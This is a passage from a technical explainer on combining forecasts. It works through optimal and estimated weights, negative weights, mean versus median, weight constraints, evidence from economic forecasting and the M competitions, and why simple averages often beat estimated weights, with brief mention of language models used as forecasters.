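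A near copy of a model adds almost no information, but it changes the weights. Adding a copy of B gives B two-thirds of the weight and raises the average's MSE from 0.9925 to 1.04. Adding a copy of A instead would lower the MSE to 0.97, but only because equal weighting gives A less than its optimal weight.

Models from different developers can also make very similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.77 between language models used as forecasters. The paper estimates that three such models are worth about 1.3 independent ones, while the formula above gives 1.18.

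A less accurate model can therefore be the more useful addition. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) combined the probabilities that five language models gave for 113 yes-or-no questions. They scored every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among the models, on a scale where always forecasting 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding Grok 4, which ranked third in individual accuracy, lowered the best score by about 1.7 points. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made similar forecasts, and excluding either one lowered it by less than 0.1 points. These differences are small, and they used the same 113 questions to choose the best combination and to score it, so the ranking may not hold exactly on new questions.

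An average of whole weather maps may have the lowest squared error and still show weather that could not occur. If two models put the same storm in different places, their average shows two areas of moderate rain, which neither model predicted. *Single Member Selection in Ensemble Forecasting* gives an example in which averaging removed the heavy rain that individual forecasts showed over the Pacific and made dry areas such as California too wet.

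### Mean or median

One extreme forecast can make a simple average much less accurate. Suppose five models forecast 19, 20, 21, 22 and 48 degrees, the last because of a data-entry mistake, and the actual temperature is 21. The mean is 26, while the median, the middle forecast, is 21. Replacing 48 with 480 would raise the mean to 112.4 but leave the median at 21.

In exchange for this protection, the median uses less of the information in ordinary forecasts. With five independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance, its MSE is 43 percent higher than the mean's. The difference is much smaller when the forecasts share most of their error. If each forecast's error has a variance of 1, with 0.8 from a common shock and 0.2 from independent mistakes, the mean of five forecasts has an MSE of 0.84 and the median 0.86, because the shock adds 0.8 to both.

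Even rare large errors can then make the median more accurate than the mean. If one of the five forecasts is off by an extra 5 units on one occasion in twenty, the mean's MSE rises to 0.89, while the median's stays at about 0.86. The choice between them therefore depends mostly on how often a forecast is far off. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging the rest, is a compromise. With only two forecasts, such as A's and B's, the mean and the median are the same.

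The median also lacks the mean's guarantee that its squared error won't exceed the members' average squared error. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, warn that people often cite the ambiguity decomposition as the reason all ensembles work, although this form of it holds only for squared error and the arithmetic mean. Suppose three models forecast 18, 18 and 24, and the outcome is 24. The members' average squared error is 24. The mean forecast of 20 has a squared error of 16, but the median of 18 has a squared error of 36 because it gives no weight to the outlying forecast, which was correct.

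In practice, the mean and the median of a set of forecasts often perform similarly. Elliott notes that when Stock and Watson compared 49 forecasting methods on many US economic series, combining the methods by either the mean or the median worked best.

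## How are weights calculated from past performance?

A simple average gives models A and B the same weight, although A is more accurate. The optimal weights depend on the variances of the two models' errors and the correlation between those errors. Simpler formulas leave out some of these quantities.

### The best weight for two forecasts

Let w be the weight on A and 1 − w the weight on B. Because the weights add up to one, the combined forecast's error is we₁ + (1 − w)e₂, where e₁ is A's error and e₂ is B's. If both models are unbiased, the combined forecast has an MSE of

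w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Setting its slope to zero gives the weight at the lowest point, which Bates and Granger derived in 1969:

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

For A and B, the optimal weight on A is (1.21 − 0.88)/(1.00 + 1.21 − 1.76) = 0.33/0.45 = 0.73. The resulting MSE is 0.968, which is 3.2 percent below A's and 2.5 percent below the simple average's. So even a forecaster who knew the true error variances and covariance would gain little from weighting these two models.

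The denominator, 0.45, is the variance of e₁ − e₂, the difference between the two errors. It also determines how much a wrong weight costs. The combined error at any weight w equals the combined error at w* plus (w − w*)(e₁ − e₂). At the optimum, the combined error is uncorrelated with e₁ − e₂, because otherwise a small change in the weight would lower the MSE. The two parts therefore contribute separately:

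MSE at w = MSE at w* + (w − w*)² × variance of (e₁ − e₂)

If w is the weight on A, the MSE of the combination of A and B is 0.968 + 0.45(w − 0.733)². Any w between 0.58 and 0.88 raises the MSE by no more than about 0.01, or 1 percent, above its minimum, and any w between 0.47 and 1 does at least as well as using A alone. But the increase grows with the square of the distance from 0.733, so putting all the weight on B adds 0.242.

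### Three or more forecasts

With m forecasts, the calculation uses the error covariance matrix Σ, a square table with the error variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. The optimal weights are

w* = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**)

where **1** is a column of m ones and **1**′ is the same column written as a row. In words, the forecaster inverts Σ, adds up each row of the inverse, and divides each row's sum by the total of all the rows. Elliott shows that the lowest possible MSE is 1/(**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**). For A and B, the row sums of the inverse are 0.758 and 0.275, which add up to 1.033, so A's weight is again 0.73 and the MSE is 1/1.033 = 0.968.

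A model's optimal weight depends on the other models in the pool as well as on its own accuracy. Suppose the errors of a third model, C, have a standard deviation of 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the errors of both A and B. The optimal weights are then 0.55 on A, 0.15 on B and 0.30 on C. C is the least accurate of the three, but it gets twice B's weight because most of B's information is already in A. These weights give an MSE of 0.862, compared with 0.881 for the simple average.

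Elliott proves that equal weights are optimal exactly when every row of Σ has the same sum, which doesn't require equal variances or equal correlations. A less accurate forecast can get the same weight as the others if its errors are less correlated with theirs. For A and B alone, the row sums are 1.88 and 2.09, so A should get more weight.

### When the best weight is negative

The next table keeps the error standard deviations of A and B at 1.0 and 1.1 and changes only the correlation.

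| ρ | Optimal weight on A | Optimal weight on B | MSE with optimal weights | MSE of simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.548 | 0.553 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.818 | 0.828 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.968 | 0.993 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.000 | 1.048 |
| 0.95 | 1.375 | −0.375 | 0.983 | 1.075 |
| 0.99 | 3.78 | −2.78 | 0.752 | 1.097 |

B's weight is zero when the correlation equals the ratio of the two standard deviations, 1.0/1.1 = 0.91, and negative when the correlation is higher. Correlations this high are realistic, since the most common values among the professional forecasters Elliott studied were close to one.

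A negative weight puts the combined forecast outside the range of the individual ones. At a correlation of 0.95, if A forecasts 20 degrees and B forecasts 22, the combination forecasts 1.375 × 20 − 0.375 × 22 = 19.25. The two models tend to miss in the same direction, and B tends to miss by more. So when B's forecast is above A's, A's is more likely to be too high than too low, and the formula corrects for this by setting the combined forecast below A's. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) describes negative weights as a way to correct forecasts that all overestimate or all underestimate the outcome.

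In larger pools, a forecast can get a negative weight even when correlations aren't high. Suppose six forecasts have equal error variances, and the first forecast's errors have a correlation of 0.25 with the errors of each of the other five, whose errors are uncorrelated with one another. Radchenko and colleagues derive a condition by which the first forecast's weight is negative whenever its correlations with the others add up to more than one, and here they add up to 1.25.

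Negative weights are risky because they depend on small differences between similar models. When the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.95, B's negative weight depends on a correlation of only 0.13 between A's error and the gap between the two forecasts. If a short record makes B look like the better model, with the two standard deviations swapped, the formula gives A a weight of −0.375 and B a weight of 1.375. The true MSE is then 1.35, which is worse than using A alone, B alone or their average.

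This example also shows the limits of the rule about moderate mistakes. When two forecasts are highly correlated, the variance of e₁ − e₂ is small, so a given mistake in the weight adds less to the combined forecast's error variance. But the mistakes can be much larger. Clemen and Winkler (1986) warn that the estimated covariance matrix can be quite unstable without a large data set, especially when correlations are high.

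### Formulas that leave out the correlations

The simplest performance weights are inversely proportional to each forecast's past MSE. A's weight is (1/1.00)/(1/1.00 + 1/1.21) = 0.55, and the combined MSE is 0.984, about a third of the way from the simple average's 0.9925 to the optimal 0.968. Inverse-MSE weights would be optimal if the errors were uncorrelated. They don't depend on how similar A and B are, so in the example with three models they put 0.40 on A, 0.33 on B and 0.28 on C.

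Forecasters have long chosen to leave out the correlations between different forecasts' errors when calculating weights. Of the five weighting schemes that Bates and Granger proposed, three use only each forecast's own errors and two also estimate the correlations. Wang and colleagues report that Newbold and Granger in 1974, and Winkler and Makridakis in 1983, found the schemes without correlations more successful. Both studies used more series and forecasts than Bates and Granger did.

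Stock and Watson generalised the formula in 1998 by making the weights proportional to 1/MSEᵏ. With k = 0 the weights are equal, with k = 1 they are the usual inverse-MSE weights, and a large k gives nearly all the weight to the model with the best record. The best k depends on the correlation, which the formula leaves out. For A and B, k = 5 would give A a weight of 0.72, which is close to the optimum only by coincidence.

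Weights from information criteria turn out to be closely related. An information criterion scores a model by how well it fits the data, with a penalty for each constant the analyst had to estimate. The best known is Akaike's information criterion (AIC). For normally distributed errors it is, apart from a term shared by all the models,

AIC = n ln(MSE) + 2 × (number of estimated constants)

where n is the number of observations and the MSE is that of the fitted model on the same data. A lower AIC is better, and each model's weight is proportional to exp(−AIC/2). If two models have equally many constants, this is the same as using 1/MSEᵏ with k = n/2. With MSEs of 1.00 and 1.21, A would get 0.72 after 10 observations, 0.98 after 40 and more than 0.999 after 100.

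Wang and colleagues explain that an AIC weight can be read as the probability that a model is the best approximation in the pool to the process that generated the data. The weights move towards A because more data make it clearer that A is better than B, even though the best mixture still has 27 percent of B in it. Weighting can still be more accurate than picking one model, as in a 2011 study by Stephan Kolassa, cited by Wang and colleagues, that compared combining exponential smoothing models using such weights with selecting one by the same criterion. A forecaster can't calculate an AIC weight for an expert's judgment, because the calculation requires the number of estimated constants, which isn't known for a judgment.

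Another method uses only the order of the models' past MSEs. The best model gets a weight proportional to 1, the second to 1/2, the third to 1/3 and so on. *Forecast Combinations in R using the ForecastComb Package* (Weiss, Raviv and Roetzer, 2018), a guide to software for these methods, notes that a few extreme forecasts are unlikely to change the ranking much. But the weights don't depend on how much the MSEs differ, and Elliott objects that they fall steeply even when the variances are similar. With ten models, the first gets 34 percent of the weight and the last 3 percent, whether their MSEs differ by a factor of ten or by one part in a thousand.

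The table compares these methods for A and B, assuming that the past record shows their true MSEs.

| Method | Weight on A | MSE of combination | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.50 | 0.993 | Past accuracy and correlation |
| Inverse MSE | 0.55 | 0.984 | Correlation |
| Inverse rank | 0.67 | 0.970 | Correlation and size of the differences |
| AIC, 40 observations | 0.98 | 0.995 | Correlation |
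| A alone | 1.00 | 1.000 | B |
| Optimal | 0.73 | 0.968 | Nothing |

Inverse-rank weights do well here only because two-thirds, the weight on the higher-ranked model, happens to be close to 0.73. The ranking must also be right, but after ten forecasts B has the better record 31 percent of the time and wrongly gets the larger weight. Allowing for this, the expected MSE is 0.992, about the same as for the simple average.

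### Weights from a regression

In 1984 Granger and Ramu Ramanathan showed that forecasters can calculate weights by ordinary regression, with past outcomes as the variable to explain and past forecasts as the explanatory variables. The regression chooses the weights that would have given the lowest MSE over the training sample. They considered three versions:

- The weights must add up to one, and there is no constant.
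- The weights can add up to anything, and there is no constant.
- The weights can add up to anything, and the regression includes a constant.

The first version gives the same weights as putting estimated variances and covariances into the formula for optimal weights. Granger and Ramanathan recommended the third, which fits the training sample at least as well as the others and corrects for bias, even when all the models share it.

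Without a constant, weights that don't add up to one create a bias of their own. The combined error is then

(1 − sum of weights) × outcome + weighted sum of the individual errors

If the weights add up to 0.9 and the temperature averages 20 degrees, a combination of unbiased forecasts will be 2 degrees too low on average. This shortfall rises and falls with the temperature, so the errors on successive warm days will be similar. The economist Francis Diebold pointed out this problem in 1988.

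Adding a constant of 2 removes the average shortfall. The regression then turns a unanimous forecast of 30 degrees into 29 and one of 10 into 11. This adjustment helps if the models exaggerate departures from normal, but does harm if the regression found that pattern by chance. Clemen's *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts* (1986) replied to Granger and Ramanathan that restricting the weights can make predictions more efficient. Restricting them produced small gains in forecasts of US gross national product.

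Weiss and colleagues give an example of an unrestricted regression that produced strange weights and still forecast well. They combined five statistical models' forecasts of Britain's monthly electricity supply, using 84 months to estimate the weights and the next 39 to test them. The weights were 1.98 for one model, −1.04 for another and between −0.21 and 0.21 for the other three, with a constant of 962 gigawatt-hours. In the test months, the regression's mean absolute error was 536 gigawatt-hours, compared with 573 for the simple average and 540 for the best single model. The test covered only one series over little more than three years. Weiss and colleagues warn that when forecasts are highly correlated, small changes in the sample can shift regression weights a great deal, which often leads to poor results out of sample.

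All these methods also leave out any pattern over time in the combined forecast's errors. If the combined forecast was too low last month, it may well be too low again. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* proposes adding a fraction of the last combined error to the next forecast. With a fraction of 0.4, a forecast that was 2 too low this month would raise next month's forecast by 0.8. The paper, motivated by Bates and Granger's original example, reports that this correction often improves accuracy by more than combining the forecasts did.

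### Restricting the weights

Most methods make the weights add up to one, forbid negative weights, or do both. In *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) work out what each constraint does and argue that forecasters often choose these constraints by convention.

Any constraint makes the fit to the training sample worse or leaves it unchanged, because the regression has fewer sets of weights to choose from. Out of sample, a constraint can improve forecasts by limiting how much the weights vary from one training sample to another, but it can also make them worse by excluding the best weights. Making the weights add up to one guards against bias, but it doesn't prevent extreme weights, since 50 and −49 also add up to one. Limiting every weight to between 0 and 1 prevents extreme weights. It also tends to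 set many weights to exactly zero, so the method selects models as well as weighting them.

Zou and colleagues prove that the expected squared error has an upper limit when the weights are bounded, but give no such limit for unbounded weights. The limit describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that bounded weights are usually more accurate. To test that, they ran simulations in 16 set-ups, with 10,000 observations in each. The table gives the out-of-sample MSE of regression weights in two of these set-ups.

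| Constraint | Models with separate information | Overlapping models, extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 483 |
| Add up to one | 1.06 | 397 |
| Each between 0 and 1 | 1.02 | 22.6 |
| Both | 6.18 | 28.7 |

In the first set-up, each model uses predictors that no other model has, and the predictors are unrelated to one another. The best combination therefore adds the forecasts, with a weight near one on each. Requiring the weights to sum to one reduces accuracy only a little by itself, because negative weights on some models allow large weights on others. Forbidding negative weights as well rules this out, and the MSE rises sixfold.

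In the second set-up, neighbouring models share predictors, and the predictors occasionally take enormous values. Weights without bounds then fail badly, even with 10,000 observations. Real pools usually have overlapping models too, but few have such extreme data, so the factor of twenty is not a guide to ordinary forecasting. In each of the 16 set-ups, limiting each weight to between 0 and 1 without fixing their sum was the best of these four rules or within 2 percent of the best.

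Evidence from real forecasts also favours forbidding negative weights. Wang and colleagues describe two 1992 studies by Sevket Gunter and Celal Aksu, in which regression with this constraint was at least as accurate as the simple average and better than the other regression methods. Even when a negative weight would be optimal, forbidding it may increase the error only slightly. For A and B at a correlation of 0.95, setting B's weight to zero leaves A alone, with an MSE of 1.00 instead of 0.983. If the forecaster mistakes B for the better model, the worst possible choice under the constraint is B alone, with an MSE of 1.21 instead of the 1.35 that would result without it.

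A lower limit of zero on the weights is still arbitrary. Radchenko and colleagues tune this limit too, which allows some negative weights but rules out extreme ones. When they tested this on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, the best limit was often not zero. In many cases, lowering the limit even slightly below zero improved accuracy by more than 10 percent.

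## How often has the simple average been beaten in economics and forecasting competitions?

Forecasters have beaten the simple average many times, but usually by a few percent, and often without good evidence that the same method would do better again. In economic forecasting, weighted combinations have been more accurate than the simple average for some variables and less accurate for others. In the M4 competition, which had 100,000 series, about a third of the entries did at least as well as a simple average of three basic methods. The most accurate entry had an error nearly 10 percent lower than that average.

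When someone says that averaging works, they may mean any of three things:

- The average beats the typical model in the pool. For squared error, this is a mathematical certainty (or at worst a tie), so a study that reports only this hasn't tested anything.
- The average beats the best model in the pool. This depends on when the forecaster identifies the best model. The model that turned out best is a much tougher opponent than the one that looked best beforehand, and Timmermann's *Forecast Combinations* (2006) concludes only that combinations frequently beat the latter.
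- The average beats weighted combinations of the same forecasts. This is the forecast combination puzzle.

For A and B, the first claim is true, the second is barely true, and the third would be false for a forecaster who knew the optimal weights.

### Economic forecasts

Clemen wrote in a 1989 review that two decades of results had been "virtually unanimous" in showing that combining forecasts improves accuracy, whether the forecasts came from experts or from statistical models. Clemen also reported that the simple average was the best method or close to it in many studies, and that more complicated combinations did not generally perform very well.

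Clemen called this review a catalogue, not a critical review, and he didn't count how often the simple average won or lost. Many of the 200-odd entries are purely theoretical or come from neighbouring fields such as the psychology of judgment, so people are wrong when they cite the review, as they sometimes do, as reporting more than 200 tests of the simple average.

The catalogue also includes results that went against the average. In 1985, Agnew combined forecasts from the Blue Chip panel of US economists using Bayesian weights that changed as new results came in, and this combination beat both the mean and the median. In 1983, Ahlers and Lakonishok studied equally weighted averages of economists' forecasts from the Livingston survey. These averages did not improve on simple models, and their performance varied considerably across the ten economic variables.

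Stock and Watson tested combinations on a much larger scale in 2004. They forecast output growth in seven countries, using quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors per country. Each predictor produced its own forecast, and the benchmark was an autoregression, which uses only past growth. On average the individual forecasts were less accurate than the benchmark, and a predictor that worked well in one period or country often failed in another. But combinations of these forecasts often beat the autoregression. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, responded least to how well each predictor had done recently.

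This result is stronger than the guarantee that the average beats the typical member, because the combinations often beat the autoregression that the typical member lost to. It doesn't show that the mean beat the best predictor in each country, but the good predictors kept changing, so a forecaster at the time would have had trouble finding the best one.

In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tested whether anything could beat the simple average of economists' forecasts for the euro area, using the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters. The alternatives included trimmed means, weights based on past performance, least-squares estimates of the optimal weights, and versions of these that moved the weights part of the way towards equality. They calculated the forecasts each method would have given in the past, using only earlier outcomes to set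 the weights. Only a few methods beat the simple average for economic growth and unemployment, though the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation.

With so many methods, some would beat the average by luck. If twenty independent methods were no better than the average and each had a 5 percent chance of looking significantly better, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one did. The real methods share the same forecasts, so the true figure would be lower. Genre and colleagues therefore used White's reality check, which compares the best-performing method's advantage with the largest advantage that chance would produce among that many methods if none were truly better. After this correction, they cautioned against assuming that any of the improvements, including those for inflation, would last.

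The survey began in 1999, so it had run for fewer than 60 quarters when the study appeared, which is very little data for this question. If a forecaster knew the optimal weights for A and B, they would lower the MSE from 0.9925 to 0.968. But it would take about 1,250 independent forecasts, or more than 300 years of quarterly data, to have an 80 percent chance of showing that these weights were significantly better than equal ones. After 50 forecasts, the optimal weights would still have a higher MSE than equal weights about 29 percent of the time. A single economic study in which unequal weights narrowly beat or lose to equal ones is therefore weak evidence, and so is a failure to find a significant difference.

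Another test on the same European survey was more favourable to estimated weights. In *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone calculated the weights that minimise the MSE of growth and inflation forecasts. They found this viable even with many forecasters, provided the weights are positive and add up to one. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a viable method doesn't necessarily beat the average.

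The choice of weights can also improve or worsen accuracy much more when the forecasts are far apart. If two models forecast growth of 2.0 and 2.1 percent, moving the first model's weight from 0.5 to 0.7 changes the combined forecast by only 0.02 points. If they forecast 1.0 and 3.0 percent, the same change in weight moves it by 0.4 points.

### Oil prices and the two tails

A forecaster may also need different weights for different parts of the same forecast. *Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution* (Bjørnland, Hardy and Korobilis, 2026) combines two models of the real price of oil. A quantile model estimates separate relationships for large falls, ordinary changes and large rises, while a volatility model lets the typical size of price swings change over time. Both models forecast the 10th and 90th percentiles of the price change. The outcome should fall below the 10th percentile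 one time in ten and exceed the 90th one time in ten.

Bjørnland and colleagues scored these forecasts with a penalty that depends on the direction of the error. For the 10th percentile, a forecast that is too high costs nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount. They tried three ways of setting the weights:

- Fixed weights, including an equal split.
- Performance weights, which are inversely proportional to each model's average penalty over the previous 50 months.
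- Optimised weights, which would have given the combination the lowest penalty over the previous 75 months.

The table gives the penalties from 2008 to early 2025 relative to the volatility model's, averaged over forecast horizons of up to a year. Lower is better. In this version, the models use an index of macroeconomic uncertainty as a predictor.

| Forecast | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
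|---|---|---|
| Volatility model alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Quantile model alone | 0.81 | 1.29 |
| Equal weights | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| Performance weights | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| Optimised weights | 0.79 | 1.05 |

The equal-weight average had a lower penalty than the mean of the two models' penalties at both percentiles, but a higher penalty than the better model at each. The quantile model had the lowest penalty for large falls, and the volatility model had the lowest, by a very small margin, for large rises. A forecaster who didn't know this in advance would have done only a little worse by averaging than by picking the better model, but much worse by relying on the quantile model for large rises.

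Bjørnland and colleagues describe performance weights as an incremental improvement over fixed ones. But for the two predictors they report under both schemes, performance weights and equal weights give the same average penalties to two decimal places. This is unsurprising given the formula. If one model's penalty is 0.81 times the other's, its performance weight is 1/(1 + 0.81) = 0.55, which is close to 0.50.

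The optimised weights could be as extreme as 0 or 1. Compared with equal weights, they lowered the penalty for the 10th percentile by about 8 percent and raised it for the 90th by about 4 percent. With an index of financial uncertainty as the predictor, the penalty fell by about 8 percent for the 10th percentile and rose by about 2 percent for the 90th. So in this study, whether estimated weights beat the average depends on whether the forecaster cares more about a collapse in the oil price or a spike.

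### The Makridakis competitions

Forecasting competitions can test methods on far more series than most economic studies use. The best known are the M competitions, organised by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and colleagues. The organisers give participants the earlier values of each series, withhold the most recent ones, and score the participants' forecasts of them.

The first competition, published in 1982, had 1,001 series and included two combinations. Wang and colleagues recount that the simple average outperformed both the individual methods and the other combination, which used estimated weights. According to Clemen, the commentator Robert Winkler thought it more important that both combinations did well on most types of series. A forecaster who must use one method for thousands of different products may value this reliability more than a slightly lower average error.

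The second competition, in 1993, had only 29 series, but participants could use background information about them. The third, in 2000, had 3,003 series. In it, an average of three exponential smoothing methods was more accurate than any of the three, but a new method outside the average, called Theta, was more accurate overall. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, write that after these three competitions, combinations and relatively simple methods were seen as about as accurate as sophisticated ones.

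### M4: 100,000 series

The fourth competition, M4, took place in 2018. About 95 percent of its series were yearly, quarterly or monthly, and the rest were weekly, daily or hourly. The benchmark for judging the entries, called Comb, was the simple average of three methods:

- Simple exponential smoothing, which forecasts no change from a weighted average of past values.
- Holt's method, which adds a straight-line trend.
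- Damped exponential smoothing, in which the trend gradually flattens out.

One of the main measures of accuracy was the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE), which expresses each absolute error as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the outcome. For example, if the forecast is 90 and the outcome is 110, the absolute error is 20 and the average is 100, so the percentage error is 20 percent.

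The winning entry, by Slawek Smyl of Uber, merged exponential smoothing with a neural network. Its sMAPE was 11.4 percent, which was 9.4 percent lower than Comb's 12.6 percent. The second-place entry, which combined nine statistical methods using weights learned from many other series, had an error 6.6 percent lower than Comb's. These margins are large for economic forecasting and, with 100,000 series, very unlikely to be due to chance.

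The organisers nevertheless treated the result as a victory for combining. Of the 17 most accurate entries, 12 were combinations of mostly statistical methods, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and Their Far Reaching Contributions*. Only these 17, out of about 50 entries, did at least as well as Comb, and none of them was a pure machine-learning entry. The 12 out of 17 is hard to interpret without the share of combinations among all the entries. If most participants submitted combinations, most of the leaders would be combinations even if combining had no effect.

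Beating Comb also doesn't show that unequal weights are better than equal ones. Comb's three methods are similar, so their errors are highly correlated and averaging them can't improve accuracy much. An average of more varied methods is harder to beat. Wang and colleagues point out that an equally weighted combination came third on the yearly series, and that the median of four simple models came sixth in the competition as a whole. That median used no estimated weights, and its error was about 5 percent lower than Comb's. Choosing a better pool was therefore enough to gain most of the second-placed entry's advantage over Comb.

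### M5: averaging better models

Participants in the fifth competition, in 2020, forecast Walmart's daily sales over 28 days. The data covered 3,049 products in ten stores, or 30,490 series, and totals such as those for each store or product category brought the number to 42,840. Many products sold nothing on many days, which conventional methods handle badly. Participants also received data on prices, promotions and special events, and they could fit one model to many related series.

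Machine learning did far better here than in M4, and the winner's error was more than 20 percent below that of the main benchmark. But the top three teams all still used equally weighted averages. The winner averaged six machine-learning models that differed in how they were trained and on which data, the second-placed team averaged five versions of its forecasts, and the third averaged 43 neural networks.

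M5 shows that the simple average is useful with sophisticated models as well as crude ones. The top three teams put their effort into the models and combined them very simply. But we can't conclude that equal weights are why they did well, because the ranking doesn't show how the same models would have done with unequal weights. The teams also differed in their data processing, their choice of predictors and how they checked their models.

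The margins in M4 and M5 are not comparable. The M4 benchmark was an average of three methods, while Makridakis and colleagues measured the M5 entries against one exponential smoothing method. They applied it to each product in each store and added up the forecasts to get the totals. They chose this method because it was easy to use and the most accurate of their 24 benchmarks. M5 also used a different error measure and a different kind of data.

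### How the choice of benchmark changes the tally

The same forecast can look much better or only slightly better, depending on what it is compared with. In *Ensemble Forecasting of Power Quality Parameters*, Domagk, Feistel and colleagues (2026) forecast disturbances in the German and Estonian electricity grids, such as voltage flicker. They fitted eight models to 105 weeks of data for each of 716 series and forecast the next 52 weeks. They then combined every set of two or more models in four different ways, which gave 988 combinations.

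The best of these was the median of four models, with an sMAPE of 17.68 percent. The table compares it with three possible benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Benchmark's error | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Same week of the previous year | 20.88% | 15% |
| Mean error of the eight models | 21.17% | 16% |
| Best single model | 18.22% | 3% |

Even the 3 percent is probably too favourable to combining. Domagk and colleagues picked the best of 988 combinations after seeing the outcomes, but the best single model from only eight. The hundredth-best combination had an error of 18.19 percent, so the other 888 were at most marginally better than the best single model. The series also came from only 27 sites, and many probably rose and fell together, so 716 overstates the amount of independent evidence.

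The comparison with weights has the opposite bias, because the weights came from the models' accuracy over the same 52 weeks, which a real forecaster could not have known. Even with this advantage, the weighted combinations of the same four models had errors of 17.74 and 17.77 percent, slightly higher than the median's. The simple average of the four models was not among the five best combinations, so its error was at least 17.77 percent, no better than that of either weighted combination.

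### Selective reporting

Published comparisons may also be unrepresentative of all those researchers have made. Researchers who propose a new weighting method usually want to show that it beats the simple average, and they can choose among many datasets, periods and measures of error. If the method beats the average on three datasets out of ten, a paper that reports only those three will look convincing.

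Direct evidence of this problem comes from finance, where investors face a similar choice between spreading their money equally over all assets and calculating optimal shares. Li (2016), in *Sample selection bias, return moments*, used many datasets to test thirteen published methods that were supposed to beat equal shares. Most did significantly worse than equal shares on average, and none did significantly better in more than 10 percent of the datasets. The failure rate may well be lower for forecasting methods, because expected returns are notoriously hard to estimate. But researchers in both fields are equally free to choose where they test a new method.

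Competitions limit this freedom because the organisers choose the series and participants must commit to their forecasts before the outcomes are known. In M5, each team could submit up to five sets of forecasts a day during a practice period and see how accurate they were. For the final four weeks, each team got no feedback and could enter only one set. The organisers also sent ten predictions about the results to a journal editor five days before the competition began, so that they could not present later explanations as predictions.

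## Why do estimated weights so often lose to equal ones?

Optimal weights would never lose to equal ones if the forecaster knew them, but they have to be estimated from past errors, which reflect chance as well as information about the models. If the training sample is short or the models are similar, the chance part can increase the forecast error by more than the information reduces it. Most explanations of the forecast combination puzzle are versions of this argument. The main alternative is that the best weights change over time, so even a perfect estimate for the past would be wrong for the future.

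### How far off is an estimated weight?

*A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes the puzzle to error in estimating the weights. The argument is clearest when the optimal weights are equal. The simple average then uses the optimal weights without needing any data, while any estimation error moves the weights away from them. This raises the mean squared error of the combination with estimated weights by roughly the average squared difference between the two combined forecasts.

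If the optimal weights are unequal, both methods get them wrong. Equal weighting is off by a fixed amount, which for A is 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23. A regression estimate is about right on average but varies from one training sample to another. For A and B, if the errors are independent from one occasion to the next, the variance of the estimated weight is about

0.968/(0.45 × T)

where 0.968 is the MSE with optimal weights, 0.45 is the variance of the difference between the two models' errors, and T is the number of past forecasts. With T = 40, the standard deviation is 0.23, so the regression typically misses the best weight by as much as equal weighting does. With T = 10, more than a third of the estimates fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

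Wallis later described the same trade-off. When forecasts have similar error variances, the squared bias from imposing equal weights is smaller than the variance from estimating the weights.

Smith and Wallis supported their explanation with simulations and a reanalysis of a 2003 study by Stock and Watson, which examined how leading indicators performed around the 2001 US recession. They concluded that the simple average's advantage in that example had "no practical significance". If so, part of the puzzle comes from counting negligible differences as wins.

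They also recommended leaving the correlations out of the formula, and A and B show why this can help. After 40 forecasts, A's inverse-MSE weight centres on 0.55 instead of the optimal 0.73, but its standard deviation is only about 0.05.

### What changes when the weights are random?

The usual proof that optimal weights can't lose treats them as fixed numbers. Claeskens and colleagues redo the calculation for weights that vary with the training sample. If the weight w and the forecasts f₁ and f₂ are jointly normal, estimating w adds two terms to the variance of the combined forecast:

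variance of w × variance of (f₁ − f₂) + [covariance of w and (f₁ − f₂)]²

The first term is the error added by using a weight that is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The second arises because forecasters often estimate the models and the weights from the same data, so a model's weight may tend to be high when its forecast is high.

That covariance can also bias the combination, even if each forecast is unbiased. Suppose one model is always right, while another is 1 too high half the time and 1 too low the other half. If the second model's weight is 0.6 when it is too high and 0.4 when it is too low, the combined forecast is 0.1 too high on average. A simple average avoids this bias because its weights never change.

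To measure these effects, Claeskens and colleagues followed one of Smith and Wallis's simulations, in which each value of a series depended on the previous two. One model used only the latest value, and the other only the value before it. The models had their true constants, so only the weights had to be estimated, from 30 observations. They ran the simulation a million times in each setting.

In 13 settings, the two past values had the same influence on the next one, and the estimated optimal weights gave an error variance 3 to 4 percent higher than equal weights. In 13 other settings, the influences differed, and the estimated optimal weights were clearly better in five, by as much as 16 percent, but tied in one and did worse in seven. Inverse-MSE weights did better than equal ones in ten of those 13 settings and worse in the other three, by less than half a percent.

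Random weights can bias a combination in theory, but in these simulations the squared bias was negligible in every setting, and nearly all the loss of accuracy came from the extra variance.

### How long a record do the weights need?

Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts – On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*, reduce the comparison to a simple rule. Estimated optimal weights have a lower expected MSE than equal ones only if

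(MSE of simple average − MSE with optimal weights) / MSE with optimal weights > (m − 1)/T

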